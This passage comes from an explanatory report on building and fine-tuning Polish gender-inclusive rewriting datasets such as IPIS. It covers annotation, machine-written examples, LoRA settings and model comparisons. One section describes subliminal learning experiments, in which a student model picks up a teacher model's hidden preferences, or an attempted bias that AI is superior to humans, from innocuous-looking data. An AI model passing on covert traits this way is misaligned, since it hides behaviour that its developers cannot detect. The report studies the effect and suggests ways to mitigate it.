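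None of the three mentions women, men or grammar, so the model has to learn from the answers that "excluding" refers to masculine nouns. But someone who asks for a text without harmful content may be thinking of insults. Because other edits are banned, an annotator would leave an insult in place and change only the gendered forms. A model trained on enough such examples might learn to treat a request to remove harmful content as a request for feminine endings.

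### The size of the set

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 23,532 | 2,732 | 5,278 |
| Translation | 1,728 | 304 | 456 |

Developers use the development examples to check progress during training and keep the test examples for the end. For translation, the competition's organisers merged the development and test examples, so Wróblewska reports 760 test items. The organisers split the proofreading test set into two halves of 2,639 examples each, one for trial submissions and one for the final ranking.

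Translation makes up less than 7% of the training examples. *Dataset Card for Es-Inclusive-Language-it* describes a Spanish dataset for the same kind of rewriting, with 4,196 training examples.

### Texts that should stay as they are

Some IPIS examples have a target identical to the source. Training needs them to teach the model when to leave a masculine noun unchanged. If every masculine noun in the data were followed by a star or a feminine form, training would never penalise a needless addition. A model could then reach a low penalty by changing every masculine noun, and would also change nouns that refer only to men, such as the players on a men's volleyball team.

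The most useful examples of this kind come in pairs that differ in one respect. Paszkowska (2025), in *Instruction fine-tuning using pragmatic layer*, wrote one such pair for her competition entry. *Pan Kowalski jest lekarzem* (Mr Kowalski is a doctor) stays the same, while *Pani Anna jest lekarzem* (Ms Anna is a doctor) becomes *Pani Anna jest lekarką*. Both originals end in *jest lekarzem*, so only the title and name can explain why one changes and the other does not. She put her examples in the instructions, but the same design would work in training data too.

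Wróbel's entry, which used prompting without training, suggests what happens without such examples. In his prompt for translating into Polish, he stated in capitals that asterisk forms were obligatory, and each of the four examples contained at least two. The model then added asterisks to nouns that do not refer to people, including the European Commission (*Komisja\**), the member states and the treaties. Models trained on IPIS can also overuse asterisks. Czajka's model wrote about the protection of *konsument\*ów/ek* (consumers) where Polish has a neutral adjective for "consumer".

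According to the card, passages that are already neutral stay unchanged. A good set also needs passages whose masculine nouns do refer to men. The card does not mention whole passages of that kind, although the jury example contains one such noun (*laureat*). Wróblewska and Żuk balanced the training, development and test sets so that each has the same proportion of inclusive changes, but they do not report that proportion.

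That number probably affects how cautious the model becomes. With many unchanged texts, a model should make fewer needless changes but miss more of the needed ones. Wróblewska and Żuk found that their trained models usually had higher precision than recall, which they interpret as caution. Llama-PLLuM-8B, the best of the smaller models, had a precision of 61.91% and a recall of 46.40%. The share of unchanged texts may be part of the reason. A developer who wanted the model to make more changes could test this by removing some of the unchanged texts.

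### Cases that depend on facts about the world

Sometimes the right answer depends on a fact that the text does not contain. Wróblewska gives this example:

> Polscy olimpijczycy, w tym siatkarze, wrócili do kraju.

In English: "Polish Olympians, including the volleyball players, have returned to the country." Both nouns are masculine. She rewrites the sentence as follows:

> Polskie olimpijki i polscy olimpijczycy – siatkarze – wróciły/wrócili do kraju.

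The new version mentions the women first and then the male volleyball players. Her reason is that only women and the men's volleyball team won medals for Poland at the 2024 Paris Olympics. To produce this answer, a model would have to know the results and guess which Games the sentence is about.

The example also shows how this kind of editing can go wrong. By removing "including", Wróblewska made a true sentence false and broke her own ban on other edits. The volleyball players were not the only Polish men to win medals in Paris, since a men's crew won bronze in the quadruple sculls. The original sentence does not mention medals anyway, and other Polish men competed without winning one. She only needed to add the women and keep "including the volleyball players". If annotators made changes like this in the training data, the model would learn to insert supposed facts into people's texts.

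Her other case works better. It concerns two English sentences that a model has to translate into Polish:

| English | Accepted translation of "patients" | Rejected translations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated Eye Clinic positively. | *pacjenci i pacjentki* (both) | masculine only, feminine only |
| Patients rated Medifem positively. | *pacjentki* (feminine) | masculine only, both |

The two sentences differ only in the name of the clinic, but Medifem is a women's clinic, so a model that always writes both forms or always writes the masculine gets the second sentence wrong. The norm here is to describe the people who are there, and following it takes more knowledge than applying a rule about word endings.

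It also takes a judgement about how sure the writer has to be that a group includes both women and men. Wróblewska accepts both forms for the eye clinic because women and men can both be treated there and it is *likely* that both left ratings. For Medifem, she says men cannot be patients. That is too strong if a trans man can need a gynaecologist, and Wróblewska and colleagues say in the article that inclusive language should not discriminate against trans people. Many other groups, such as midwives or miners, are mostly but not entirely of one sex. The prompt does not state how likely it has to be that a group is mixed before the writer names both women and men.

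The safest training examples are those in which the text makes clear who is meant. Examples that depend on outside knowledge can teach a model to use facts it has already learned, but if it hasn't learned them, the training rewards guessing. An annotator could reduce this risk by adding a sentence of context, for instance that Medifem treats only women.

### Would two experts write the same answer?

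IPIS had two annotators for each text, so the team could have measured how often they agreed, but neither the papers nor the card gives a figure. The card also does not give the rate at which the senior annotator rejected versions.

Agreement between annotators would show how clear the written rule is. Paszkowska's examples suggest that it leaves annotators a lot of choice. She replaces *studenci* (students), in a sentence about writing a report, with the pair *studenci/studentki*, but replaces *kierownicy* (managers), in a sentence about meeting at a conference, with *osoby kierujące* (people who manage). Both are masculine plurals for people of unknown gender, and another annotator could easily have done the reverse.

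The figure would also help in interpreting the models' scores. The scoring program treats a star, a slash and a joined pair as equivalent, but it does not match a neutral phrase with a pair. A model with an F1 of 60 would be close to a human expert if one annotator's versions scored 70 against the other's, but far behind if they scored 95.

Even the feminine nouns vary. The prompt's word for workers, *pracowni\*cy/czki*, contains the feminine *pracowniczki*, while the word in the Charter example, *pracownic\*y/e*, contains *pracownice*. Both feminine forms mean "women workers". The competition scores translations by their overlap with the reference text, so a model that used the prompt's form would lose points here.

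The people who wrote the examples knew the rule unusually well. Wróblewska and Żuk describe the annotators as experts in Polish linguistics. The card names a team of seven, and three of them, including Wróblewska, also wrote the article that sets out the rule. This should make the examples more consistent, but it also means nobody has shown whether an outsider could apply the rule from the written version alone, as a company would have to do to extend the set to its own documents.

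### How many examples are enough

*LIMA* (Chunting Zhou and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. Human judges found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Adding more examples of the same kind helped little, but using better and more varied ones improved the results. The researchers argued that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in. An earlier project at OpenAI tried to change a model's behaviour on sensitive topics with just 80 examples.

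IPIS has more than 23 times as many proofreading examples as LIMA had in total. LIMA's argument may apply less well here, because pretraining text contains few inclusive Polish forms and the asterisk notation is new. The model has to learn how to build thousands of word forms as well as when to use them. But it should already have learned from pretraining that Emanuel Ax is a man, so learning when to use the forms may take fewer examples than learning to spell them.

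The 2025 competition gives some indirect evidence that the number of examples affects whether training works better than prompting. For proofreading, with 23,532 examples, Majczyk's trained model reached an F1 of 60.39, while Wróbel's prompted one reached 7.94. For translation, with 1,728 examples, Wróbel's prompted model reached a chrF of 84.03, while the best trained entry reached 58.84. Wróbel had chosen not to train because the set was so small. But the tasks, metrics and models also differ, so the number of examples is only one possible explanation.

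Wróblewska and Żuk also blame the small number for their own weak results in translation into Polish. They warn that too few examples can make a model learn narrow patterns and overwrite what it could do before. The chrF scores of two of their models, with requests in English and no system prompt, fit this only in part:

| Model | Polish to English, before → after training | English to Polish, before → after training |
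|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 72.50 → 77.93 | 65.30 → 55.92 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 75.78 → 49.01 | 59.66 → 65.99 |

Mistral-Nemo improved at translating into inclusive Polish and got worse in the other direction, while Bielik did the reverse. If 1,728 examples were too few to teach translation into inclusive Polish, Mistral-Nemo should not have improved at it. Bielik's scores for translation into Polish are also mixed, since its BLEU rose from 27.39 to 35.04 while its chrF fell. The starting model and the training settings probably matter as well as the number of examples, and it may also matter that the texts seem to come from only three documents.

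A direct way to test how much of the annotators' work was necessary would be to train the same model on 1,000, 5,000 and all 23,532 proofreading examples and compare the F1 scores. Neither Wróblewska and Żuk nor the competition's entrants did this, so a developer planning a similar dataset for another language still has to guess how many examples to collect.

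## Human-written or machine-written examples

Wróblewska and Żuk trained their models only on manually prepared IPIS examples, although a language model could have written the examples much faster than a team of annotators. They wanted to keep their models from reinforcing biases or imitating the undesirable behaviour of larger models.

They compared their trained models with untuned ones, with few-shot prompting and with a system prompt, but they did not train a model on machine-written examples. Their results show that hand-written examples work, but not what a developer would lose, if anything, by using machine-written ones.

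Machine-written examples could cause two problems. They may contain mistakes that a careful reader would notice, such as a masculine noun left unchanged, and they may pass on habits that no reader could find in the text. Human checking helps with the mistakes, but not necessarily with the habits.

### Mistakes a reader can find

A model can write good examples of a norm only if it can follow the norm itself, at least when given instructions. The untuned models in the IPIS tests could not do this. Even when Bielik-11B had the full guidelines in its prompt, fewer than 2% of its changes were right, so a model trained on its drafts would mostly learn errors.

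These were small open models, though, and a much larger model can write the examples. GPT-3.5 wrote GenderAlign's preferred answers well, but it had probably already learned to avoid sexist remarks, while few models will have been trained on the asterisk notation. A large current model might still use the notation correctly if the prompt included the guidelines and some examples. The developer would then pay for the large model and its long prompt only once, to generate the training data, and the fine-tuned small model would need neither.

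Fluent machine text can have subtler faults. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the training examples for PLLuM, a family of Polish models funded by the Polish government. They show a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4 that asks a professor for an appointment. The e-mail serves its purpose, but it follows English punctuation rules and begins by hoping that the message finds the professor in good health, an English formula that sounds unnatural in Polish.

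Early PLLuM models switched between Polish and English conventions when they wrote e-mails. Fewer than 100 carefully written examples fixed this. Pęzik and colleagues see this as a reason to write such examples by hand. However, they don't describe a run with 100 machine-written e-mails corrected by an editor, so careful editing may have mattered more than who wrote the first draft.

The same e-mails also differ in how they mark gender, which the paper does not discuss. The GPT-4-style message has *chciałabym/chciałbym* for "I would like", giving both the feminine and the masculine verb because the sender could be anyone. The paper's own example of correct Polish style has only the masculine *chciałbym*. Two e-mails are weak evidence, and the second may have a male sender. But people also write in the generic masculine unless they have a reason not to. The IPIS annotators avoided it because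 they were applying a written rule, and a developer can give the same rule to a model.

### Traits a reader cannot find

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran a version of the experiment with these steps:

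1. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continued thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about the animal.
5. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

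When the animal was a wolf, the student, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on data that contained only numbers, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers, with its usual system prompt in place.

Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this when the two models start from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. The student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input $x$, the matrix $J(x)$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes, so the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

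$$\Delta_S = \eta \sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying by $\Delta$ shows whether this step goes in the teacher's direction:

$$\Delta^\top \Delta_S = \eta \sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, so the expression is no longer a sum of squares and the step could point toward or away from the teacher. The argument covers one small step, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish its size.

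Cloud and colleagues also did not find the effect between models with different starting weights, which suggested that a developer could avoid it by having an unrelated model write the examples. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that this works only in part. They trained many small students on number sequences and compared them with control students, whose numbers came from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain among those students.

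| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

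The medians leave out the student models that did not beat every control, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller. Using examples written by an unrelated model therefore removes most of the risk, at least for number sequences. The risk may be greater for ordinary text, since Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

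Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of these matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it even after training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Wróblewska and Żuk used LoRA, so a developer who copied their method with machine-written examples would be using a technique that both teams found can transfer a trait.

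The effect also depends on the prompt. With the same training, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues tested without the system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the ordinary method, in which a prompt gives the teacher its preference, produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models. The method failed for a more complex bias, the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

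For a set like IPIS, the risk is probably lower than for most machine-written data. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the few tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's. When they left these tokens out of training, the effect disappeared. In proofreading, the model copies most of the text and chooses little besides the new endings, so few such tokens can occur. It has more choice of words in translation, and much more in letters or stories.

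The student already has the masculine habit from pretraining, so it hardly needs to learn it from hidden patterns in the examples. A developer would have more reason to worry about other traits of the model that wrote the examples, such as its opinions, which checking each example may not reveal. In some of the Pythia models, Tang and colleagues preserved 40% to 92% of the effect with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. An annotator would find it just as hard to notice a slight preference for certain words spread over thousands of examples.

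### Letting the machine write only the inputs

A training pair has an input and an answer, and a machine can write one while people write the other. In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to train a model that rewrites German inclusively. Earlier projects had used a program to make ordinary text inclusive. Amrhein and colleagues instead started with text that people had written inclusively and made a biased version of it. They used the biased version as the input and the human text as the answer.

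Removing gender-inclusive forms from a text is easier than adding them because the human writer has already marked which words refer to people. The German noun *Leiter* can mean "leader" or "ladder". A program that adds inclusive forms should change the leader to *Leiter\*in* and leave the ladder alone, so it needs some way to tell people from objects. A program that removes them finds *Leiter\*in*, which can only refer to a person, and deletes the ending.

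The same would be true in Polish. A simple program could turn *nauczyciel\*ka* into *nauczyciel* and *powin\*ien/na* into *powinien* without any information about the teacher. To do the reverse, it would need to determine whether the sentence was about a particular man.

The program's mistakes also do less harm in the inputs than they would in the answers, where the model would learn to repeat them. If the program writes a clumsy biased sentence as an input, the model still learns to produce the human-written answer. Amrhein and colleagues cite research on machine translation in which errors in the answers lowered quality more than errors in the inputs.

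They first compared the two directions in English, with 5 million text segments for each. On a set of Reddit sentences, the word error rate was 10.85% for the unchanged text, 0.46% with the older direction and 0.40% with the reverse direction. The two methods performed almost equally, which showed that reversing the direction does no harm.

For German, they replaced the hand-written rules with machine translation:

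1. They searched a large collection of web text for German sentences with inclusive forms.
2. They translated the sentences into English, which does not mark gender on most nouns for people.
3. They translated the English back into German. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the inclusive forms came back as masculine ones.
4. They copied only these changed words into the original sentence, so that the two versions differed in nothing else.

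This produced 8.8 million pairs, over 370 times the number of proofreading examples in IPIS. The trained model made fewer word errors than an elaborate rule-based system, and people rated its texts as more gender-fair than the originals. The translation models had the masculine bias that Wróblewska and Żuk wanted to avoid, but it was useful here because it affected only the inputs.

The one exception was that some of the answers were machine-written too. Inclusive singular nouns were rare in the web text, so Amrhein and colleagues had a German language model write more sentences containing them.

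The method needs a lot of inclusive text by human writers, so a Polish developer could not copy it unchanged. The asterisk notation is too new for that much text to exist. Joined pairs and slashes are older, so a search for those might find enough. The developer would also have to leave the request out of the training penalty, because otherwise the model would learn to write the masculine input as well. Wróblewska and Żuk included it.

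The German data also doesn't cover the hardest part of the Polish task, which is leaving a masculine noun unchanged when it refers to a known man. In the German test, the right answer could be an inclusive form even when a singular noun referred to a real, known person. Amrhein and colleagues did add sentences without gendered words, 30% of the data, to teach the model when to change nothing. But these sentences cannot teach a model to leave *laureat* masculine for Emanuel Ax, so annotators would probably still have to write or choose examples like that for a Polish set.

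### How PLLuM combined its sources

The PLLuM project combined human-written, converted and machine-written examples. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) reports the following shares for the 77,574 examples in the project's training set.

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organic: people wrote or adapted them | 38,106 | 49.1% |
| Converted: programs made them from existing datasets | 33,789 | 43.6% |
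| Synthetic: language models wrote them | 5,679 | 7.3% |

Converted examples come from data that people have already labelled. If a dataset marks a review as positive, for example, a template can turn the review into a question about its tone and the label into the answer. These examples are accurate but repetitive, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that too many make a model less versatile in conversation. They normally took no more than 1,000 from any one source.

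The synthetic examples mostly added topics that the annotators had not covered. For general knowledge, people wrote topics and short prompts, and the open model Mixtral-8x22B wrote the questions and then the answers. For public administration, another open model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered questions about documents from Polish government websites. A program then scored how well the documents supported the answers, and the team dropped the answers with the lowest scores.

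Kocoń and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the share of synthetic data low. Many developers' licences forbid training other models on their models' output. The output may also pass on biases that the model acquired in training. Finally, quality can decline when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. This decline is unlikely when a developer uses a model once to write examples of one norm, but the licences and biases would matter just as much.

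PLLuM's human-written half, labelled "organic", includes adapted English examples and edited machine text. The team translated, rewrote and corrected almost 6,500 English examples from public datasets. The set also includes more than 3,500 conversations, some of which early PLLuM models drafted and annotators then corrected.

Two of the seven models that Wróblewska and Żuk trained, Llama-PLLuM-8B and PLLuM-12B, came from this project, and both researchers co-authored its report. These models had therefore learned from synthetic examples before they were trained on IPIS. The rule that only people may write the examples applied to the last stage of training, so it could not remove what the models had learned earlier.

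PLLuM also suggests that developers should not assume people can check machine drafts quickly. To get preferred and rejected answers for a later stage of training, the team translated English sets by machine and had large open models correct the translations. After human checks, they kept only about 5% of the examples, because the others had changed in meaning or contained unnatural Polish. Those models date from 2024, however, and translating a whole conversation leaves more room for error than changing the endings in a text that is already Polish.

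### An experiment to settle the question

A developer could compare human-written and machine-written examples by training three copies of the same model with the same settings, source texts and requests, changing only who wrote the answers. Experts would write the first set of answers, and a strong language model would write the second, following the same guidelines. For the third, experts would correct the model's drafts. All three sets would have the same number of examples.

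The model that writes the examples should come from a different family than the model being trained, because subliminal learning is strongest between copies of the same model. It should also write several versions of the example set, because a single version could give a misleading result. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, random choices made while generating the data affected the result much more than those made during training.

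The IPIS team wrote both the training answers and the reference texts for the test, so scoring against those texts would favor a model trained on the team's answers wherever the guidelines allow a choice. For example, when two words for a female worker are both correct, that model would be more likely to pick the one the team used. Experts who had not worked on IPIS should therefore judge the rewritten texts without knowing which model produced them. They should also look for habits unrelated to the norm, such as English formulas in Polish letters.

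If the machine-written set did worse than the expert set but the corrected set did equally well, the cause would be visible mistakes, and experts could edit drafts instead of writing examples. If the model trained on corrected drafts still showed other habits of the model that wrote them, editing would not be enough, and Wróblewska and Żuk would have been right to exclude machine text altogether. Equal results from all three sets would mean that excluding machine text had no benefit for this norm. The developer should also record how many hours the experts spent on each set, because if they had to reject 19 drafts out of 20, as the PLLuM team did with its translations, writing the examples by hand might take less time.

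## Training the model on the examples

Training works the same way no matter who wrote the examples. A program takes a few of them at a time, adjusts the model's weights after each batch, and usually goes through the whole set more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch.

The developer decides which tokens count towards the penalty, which weights may change, and how large the adjustments are. Majczyk trained on the same IPIS examples as Wróblewska and Żuk but made most of these decisions differently, yet their best models scored within three points of each other.

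### Which tokens count

A developer can add up the penalties ($-\log p$ for each token) over the response alone or over the request as well. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) covers both options with one formula:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left(\lambda_p \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \log p_t \;+\; \lambda_r \sum_{t \in \text{response}} \log p_t\right)$$

The prompt is everything before the response, including any system prompt, and $N$ is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero. The usual choice, $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$, counts only the response. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes this as a mask that multiplies the penalty for each prompt token by zero. Setting both weights to 1 counts every token, so the model also learns to produce the prompt. Wróblewska and Żuk did this, as did Czajka for his translation model. Under either setting, the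 prompt still affects what the model predicts for the response.

Most of a proofreading response is easy to predict because it copies the source. As an invented example, suppose a response has 95 copied tokens and five tokens that belong to new inclusive endings. If the model gives each copied token a probability of 0.99 and each of the other five a probability of 0.01, the copied tokens add a total of about 1 to the penalty and the other five add about 23. Training on this response therefore mainly changes how the model writes the endings.

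Including the prompt in the loss also trains the model to predict the prompt. In the example about the piano jury, the source contains the masculine *Polaków*, and the response contains *Pol\*aków/ek*. Training on all tokens makes the masculine ending more probable in the source and the star more probable in the response. These effects need not cancel out, since the model can use the request and the conversation format to distinguish the two texts. But the model had already learned to predict the masculine ending before fine-tuning.

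Majczyk's average lengths for the training data show how much of an example each part takes up, measured in characters. The shares would be somewhat different in tokens.

| Part of the example | Without a system prompt | With the Polish system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | – | 75% |
| Request | 9% | 2% |
| Source text | 45% | 11% |
| Response | 46% | 11% |

Some papers argue for counting the prompt anyway. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* warns that a model trained only on responses may struggle with unfamiliar prompts and may overfit to common patterns in the responses, and it proposes giving the prompt partial weight. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instructions too, but leaving out the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, because these never change. By the same reasoning, a developer who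 counts the request should leave out a system prompt that is identical in every example.

### Which weights change

An 11-billion-parameter model has 11 billion weights, and changing all of them takes a lot of memory. For each weight in training, the widely used optimiser Adam keeps two running averages, and the program also has to hold the latest gradient, which tells it how to change the weight. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. For a weight matrix $W$, the tuned model uses

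$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, then $A$ is $r$ by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by $r$. $A$ reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into 4,096 numbers. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the change to $W$ can be, and the constant $\alpha$ scales that change. $B$ normally starts at zero, so before the first training step the model behaves exactly like the released one.

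A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. For a rank of $r$, LoRA trains $2 \times 4{,}096 \times r$ weights instead, which is 1.05 million at rank 128 and 0.26 million at rank 32.

Bielik-11B has two matrices of this size in each of its 50 layers, along with five others of different shapes. Adding LoRA to all seven at rank 128 would train about 524 million numbers, equivalent to just under 5% of the model's size. Wróblewska and Żuk say they used LoRA in every layer but don't say on which matrices. Majczyk and Czajka used it on all seven kinds.

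Majczyk saved more memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each. At that precision, the eight billion weights of his model, Qwen3-8B, take up about 4 GB, compared with 16 GB at the more common 16 bits. He could therefore train the model on gaming graphics cards with 16 GB of memory, a desktop RTX 4080 and a laptop RTX 4090.

The ratio $\alpha/r$ is easy to overlook when comparing projects. Wróblewska and Żuk set $\alpha$ to 256 at rank 128, so they multiplied $BA$ by 2. Czajka set it to 16 at rank 64, so he multiplied $BA$ by 0.25. The same $A$ and $B$ would change the weights eight times as much in the first setup. Majczyk does not report $\alpha$.

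### The starting models

Wróblewska and Żuk describe their seven starting models in an appendix, but two of the descriptions are wrong. They list Bielik-11B as built on Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama-PLLuM-8B as an 11-billion-parameter model derived from Mixtral 8x22B.

*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) explains that Bielik-11B was built from Mistral 7B v0.2. The developers took two copies of Mistral's 32 layers, removed seven layers from each where the copies met, and joined the rest into a model with 50 layers. (The report gives the number removed as eight, but only seven gives 50.) They then trained the model on 198 billion tokens, mostly to improve its Polish. According to the model card, SpeakLeash's *Bielik 11B v2.3 Instruct*, Mixtral 8x22B was used only to generate some of the instruction examples. Llama-PLLuM-8B is almost certainly based on a Llama model,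 as its name suggests. Ociepa and colleagues describe the PLLuM models as Llama and Mistral models with further training on Polish.

With the lineage corrected, most of the seven models fall into families. Mistral-7B is related to both Bielik models, Llama-8B to Llama-PLLuM-8B, and Mistral-Nemo to PLLuM-12B. After IPIS training without a system prompt, each Polish model scored 5 to 17 F1 points higher than its multilingual relative. Extra Polish training therefore seems to make the norm easier to learn, even though hardly any of that Polish can have followed the norm. The largest gap, between Bielik-11B and Mistral-7B, may also be partly due to Bielik-11B's 18 additional layers. However, Majczyk did at least as well with the multilingual Qwen3-8B, so Polish specialisation is not essential.

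Wróblewska and Żuk started from a Bielik-11B model that was an average of three instruction-tuned versions. SpeakLeash, the open-source project behind it, had used over 20 million instruction examples, about 850 for every proofreading example in IPIS. SpeakLeash had also excluded the prompts from the loss, so IPIS training that counted all tokens differed from how the model had learned to follow instructions.

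### Two sets of settings

The table compares the settings used to train Wróblewska and Żuk's best model with those used to train the model Majczyk entered in the competition. The learning rate is the number that scales each adjustment to the weights.

| | Wróblewska and Żuk | Majczyk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-8B |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 64 |
| Epochs | 3 | 2 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
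| Examples per step | 8 on each graphics card | 2 |
| Tokens counted | all | response only |
| System prompt | none | Polish |

Majczyk's training probably changed the model much more than Wróblewska and Żuk's did. His learning rate was ten times as high, and with two examples per step he made about 23,500 adjustments over two epochs, while they made at most about 8,800 over three. The unknown $\alpha$ could narrow or widen the difference.

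A learning rate of 0.00002 is low for LoRA. Ociepa and colleagues began their Polish pretraining of Bielik at the same rate, but they were training every weight in the model, and developers commonly choose a higher rate when they train only LoRA's small matrices. A higher rate might have improved the IPIS models' scores. Wróblewska and Żuk report only one set of values, so it is unclear whether they tried others. They also give Adam's two constants as 0.999 and 0.9, which are the usual values in reverse order. This may be a slip and is worth checking before repeating their work.

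Majczyk saved a copy of the model every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest penalty on the development examples. That copy came from step 23,000, near the end of training, so by this measure training for two epochs was not too long.

### Majczyk's tests of rank and loss

After the competition, Majczyk trained the model again at four other ranks and left the remaining settings alone. He had each trained model rewrite the test texts three times, because he let it choose its tokens with some randomness. The averages are:

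| Rank | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| 16 | 64.6 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
| 32 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| 64 | 65.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| 128 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 60.7 |

Majczyk concludes that ranks of 32 and above are generally better, and that rank 32 is the best choice for this task. The first conclusion looks reasonable. The models with the three larger ranks find more of the words that need changing, with recall at least 3.8 points higher than at the two smaller ranks. Their changes are right about as often, since precision hardly depends on the rank.

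The case for rank 32 over 64 or 128 is weaker. Majczyk trained one model at each rank, so the variation between the three runs reflects only the randomness in generating the answers. A second model trained at rank 32, with the examples in a different order, might have scored a point or two lower. Rank 16 did slightly worse than rank 8, which suggests that differences of this size can come from chance. He also picked the best rank by its score on the test texts, which tends to inflate that score.

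Randomness in the model's output matters when scores are this close. The competition entry scored 60.39, beating Bielik-11B by 0.54 points. Two more runs of the same trained model on the same texts averaged about 61.8, which is higher than the entry's score by more than twice that margin.

Majczyk compared the two losses in the same way. At rank 64, the model trained only on responses had an average F1 of 61.3, and a model trained on all tokens had 60.8. The difference was not significant (p = 0.19). If the two losses were equally good, a gap this large in favour of the response-only loss would occur by chance about 19 times in 100.

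He warns that such a test has little power with only three runs each. The problem is clear in his second test, which uses only the ranks of the six scores. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value would have been 0.05 even if every response-only run had scored higher than every all-token run. Again, there was only one trained model for each loss. The experiment makes a large advantage for either loss unlikely in this setup, but it can't rule out a difference of a point or two.

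### Does the system prompt do harm?

Majczyk gave his model the Polish system prompt in every training example and again at test time. Wróblewska and Żuk got their worst result for a large model by doing what seems to be the same thing. Their Bielik-11B had an F1 of 59.85 without a system prompt and 36.99 with the Polish one. They found the same direction in all seven models:

| Model after IPIS training | F1, no system prompt | F1, Polish prompt | F1, English prompt |
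|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.29 | 31.44 | 35.09 |
| Llama-8B | 48.04 | 41.65 | 43.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 52.66 | 47.88 | 45.32 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 53.04 | 42.63 | 47.79 |
| Bielik-7B | 53.49 | 49.44 | 49.49 |
| PLLuM-12B | 58.62 | 54.71 | 55.80 |
| Bielik-11B | 59.85 | 36.99 | 51.94 |

Majczyk trained Qwen3-8B only with the prompt, and it might have scored even higher without it, so the results conflict less than they seem to. His work shows that a model can learn the task well with the prompt in place, which means the prompt does not always hurt performance as much as it did with Bielik-11B.

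Counting all tokens in the loss may partly explain Bielik's fall, but it can't be the only cause. The Polish prompt makes up about 85% of the average input, and Majczyk counted only the response because he feared that a model trained on all tokens would overfit to the prompt. Wróblewska and Żuk did count all tokens, so most of each example trained their models to reproduce a fixed page of instructions. But Majczyk's own all-token model had the same prompt and still reached 60.8.

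In theory, too, the effect should be small. The model soon learns to predict text that is the same in every example, and that text then adds almost nothing to the penalty. It still increases $N$, which shrinks the response's contribution to the average. But Adam divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor changes little.

The token limit is not a good explanation either. Both projects allowed 4,096 tokens per example. Examples with the Polish prompt average about 4,200 characters, and about 99% are under 7,000. At two or more characters per token, nearly all of them fit.

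The simplest explanation would be that the models were given the prompt only at test time. A model trained on short requests might well behave oddly when 3,000 characters of rules come first. Wróblewska and Żuk state that they trained all the models with a Polish prompt, with an English prompt and without one, which would rule this out. Their description of the comparison is less clear, since it says a tuned model "can additionally be provided with" the prompt. If they added it only at test time, there is no conflict with Majczyk.

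If they trained with the prompt as they state, these differences between the two projects remain:

- Majczyk started from a different model, and a newer one than most of the seven.
- He used a higher learning rate and more steps, with half the rank and an unknown $\alpha$.
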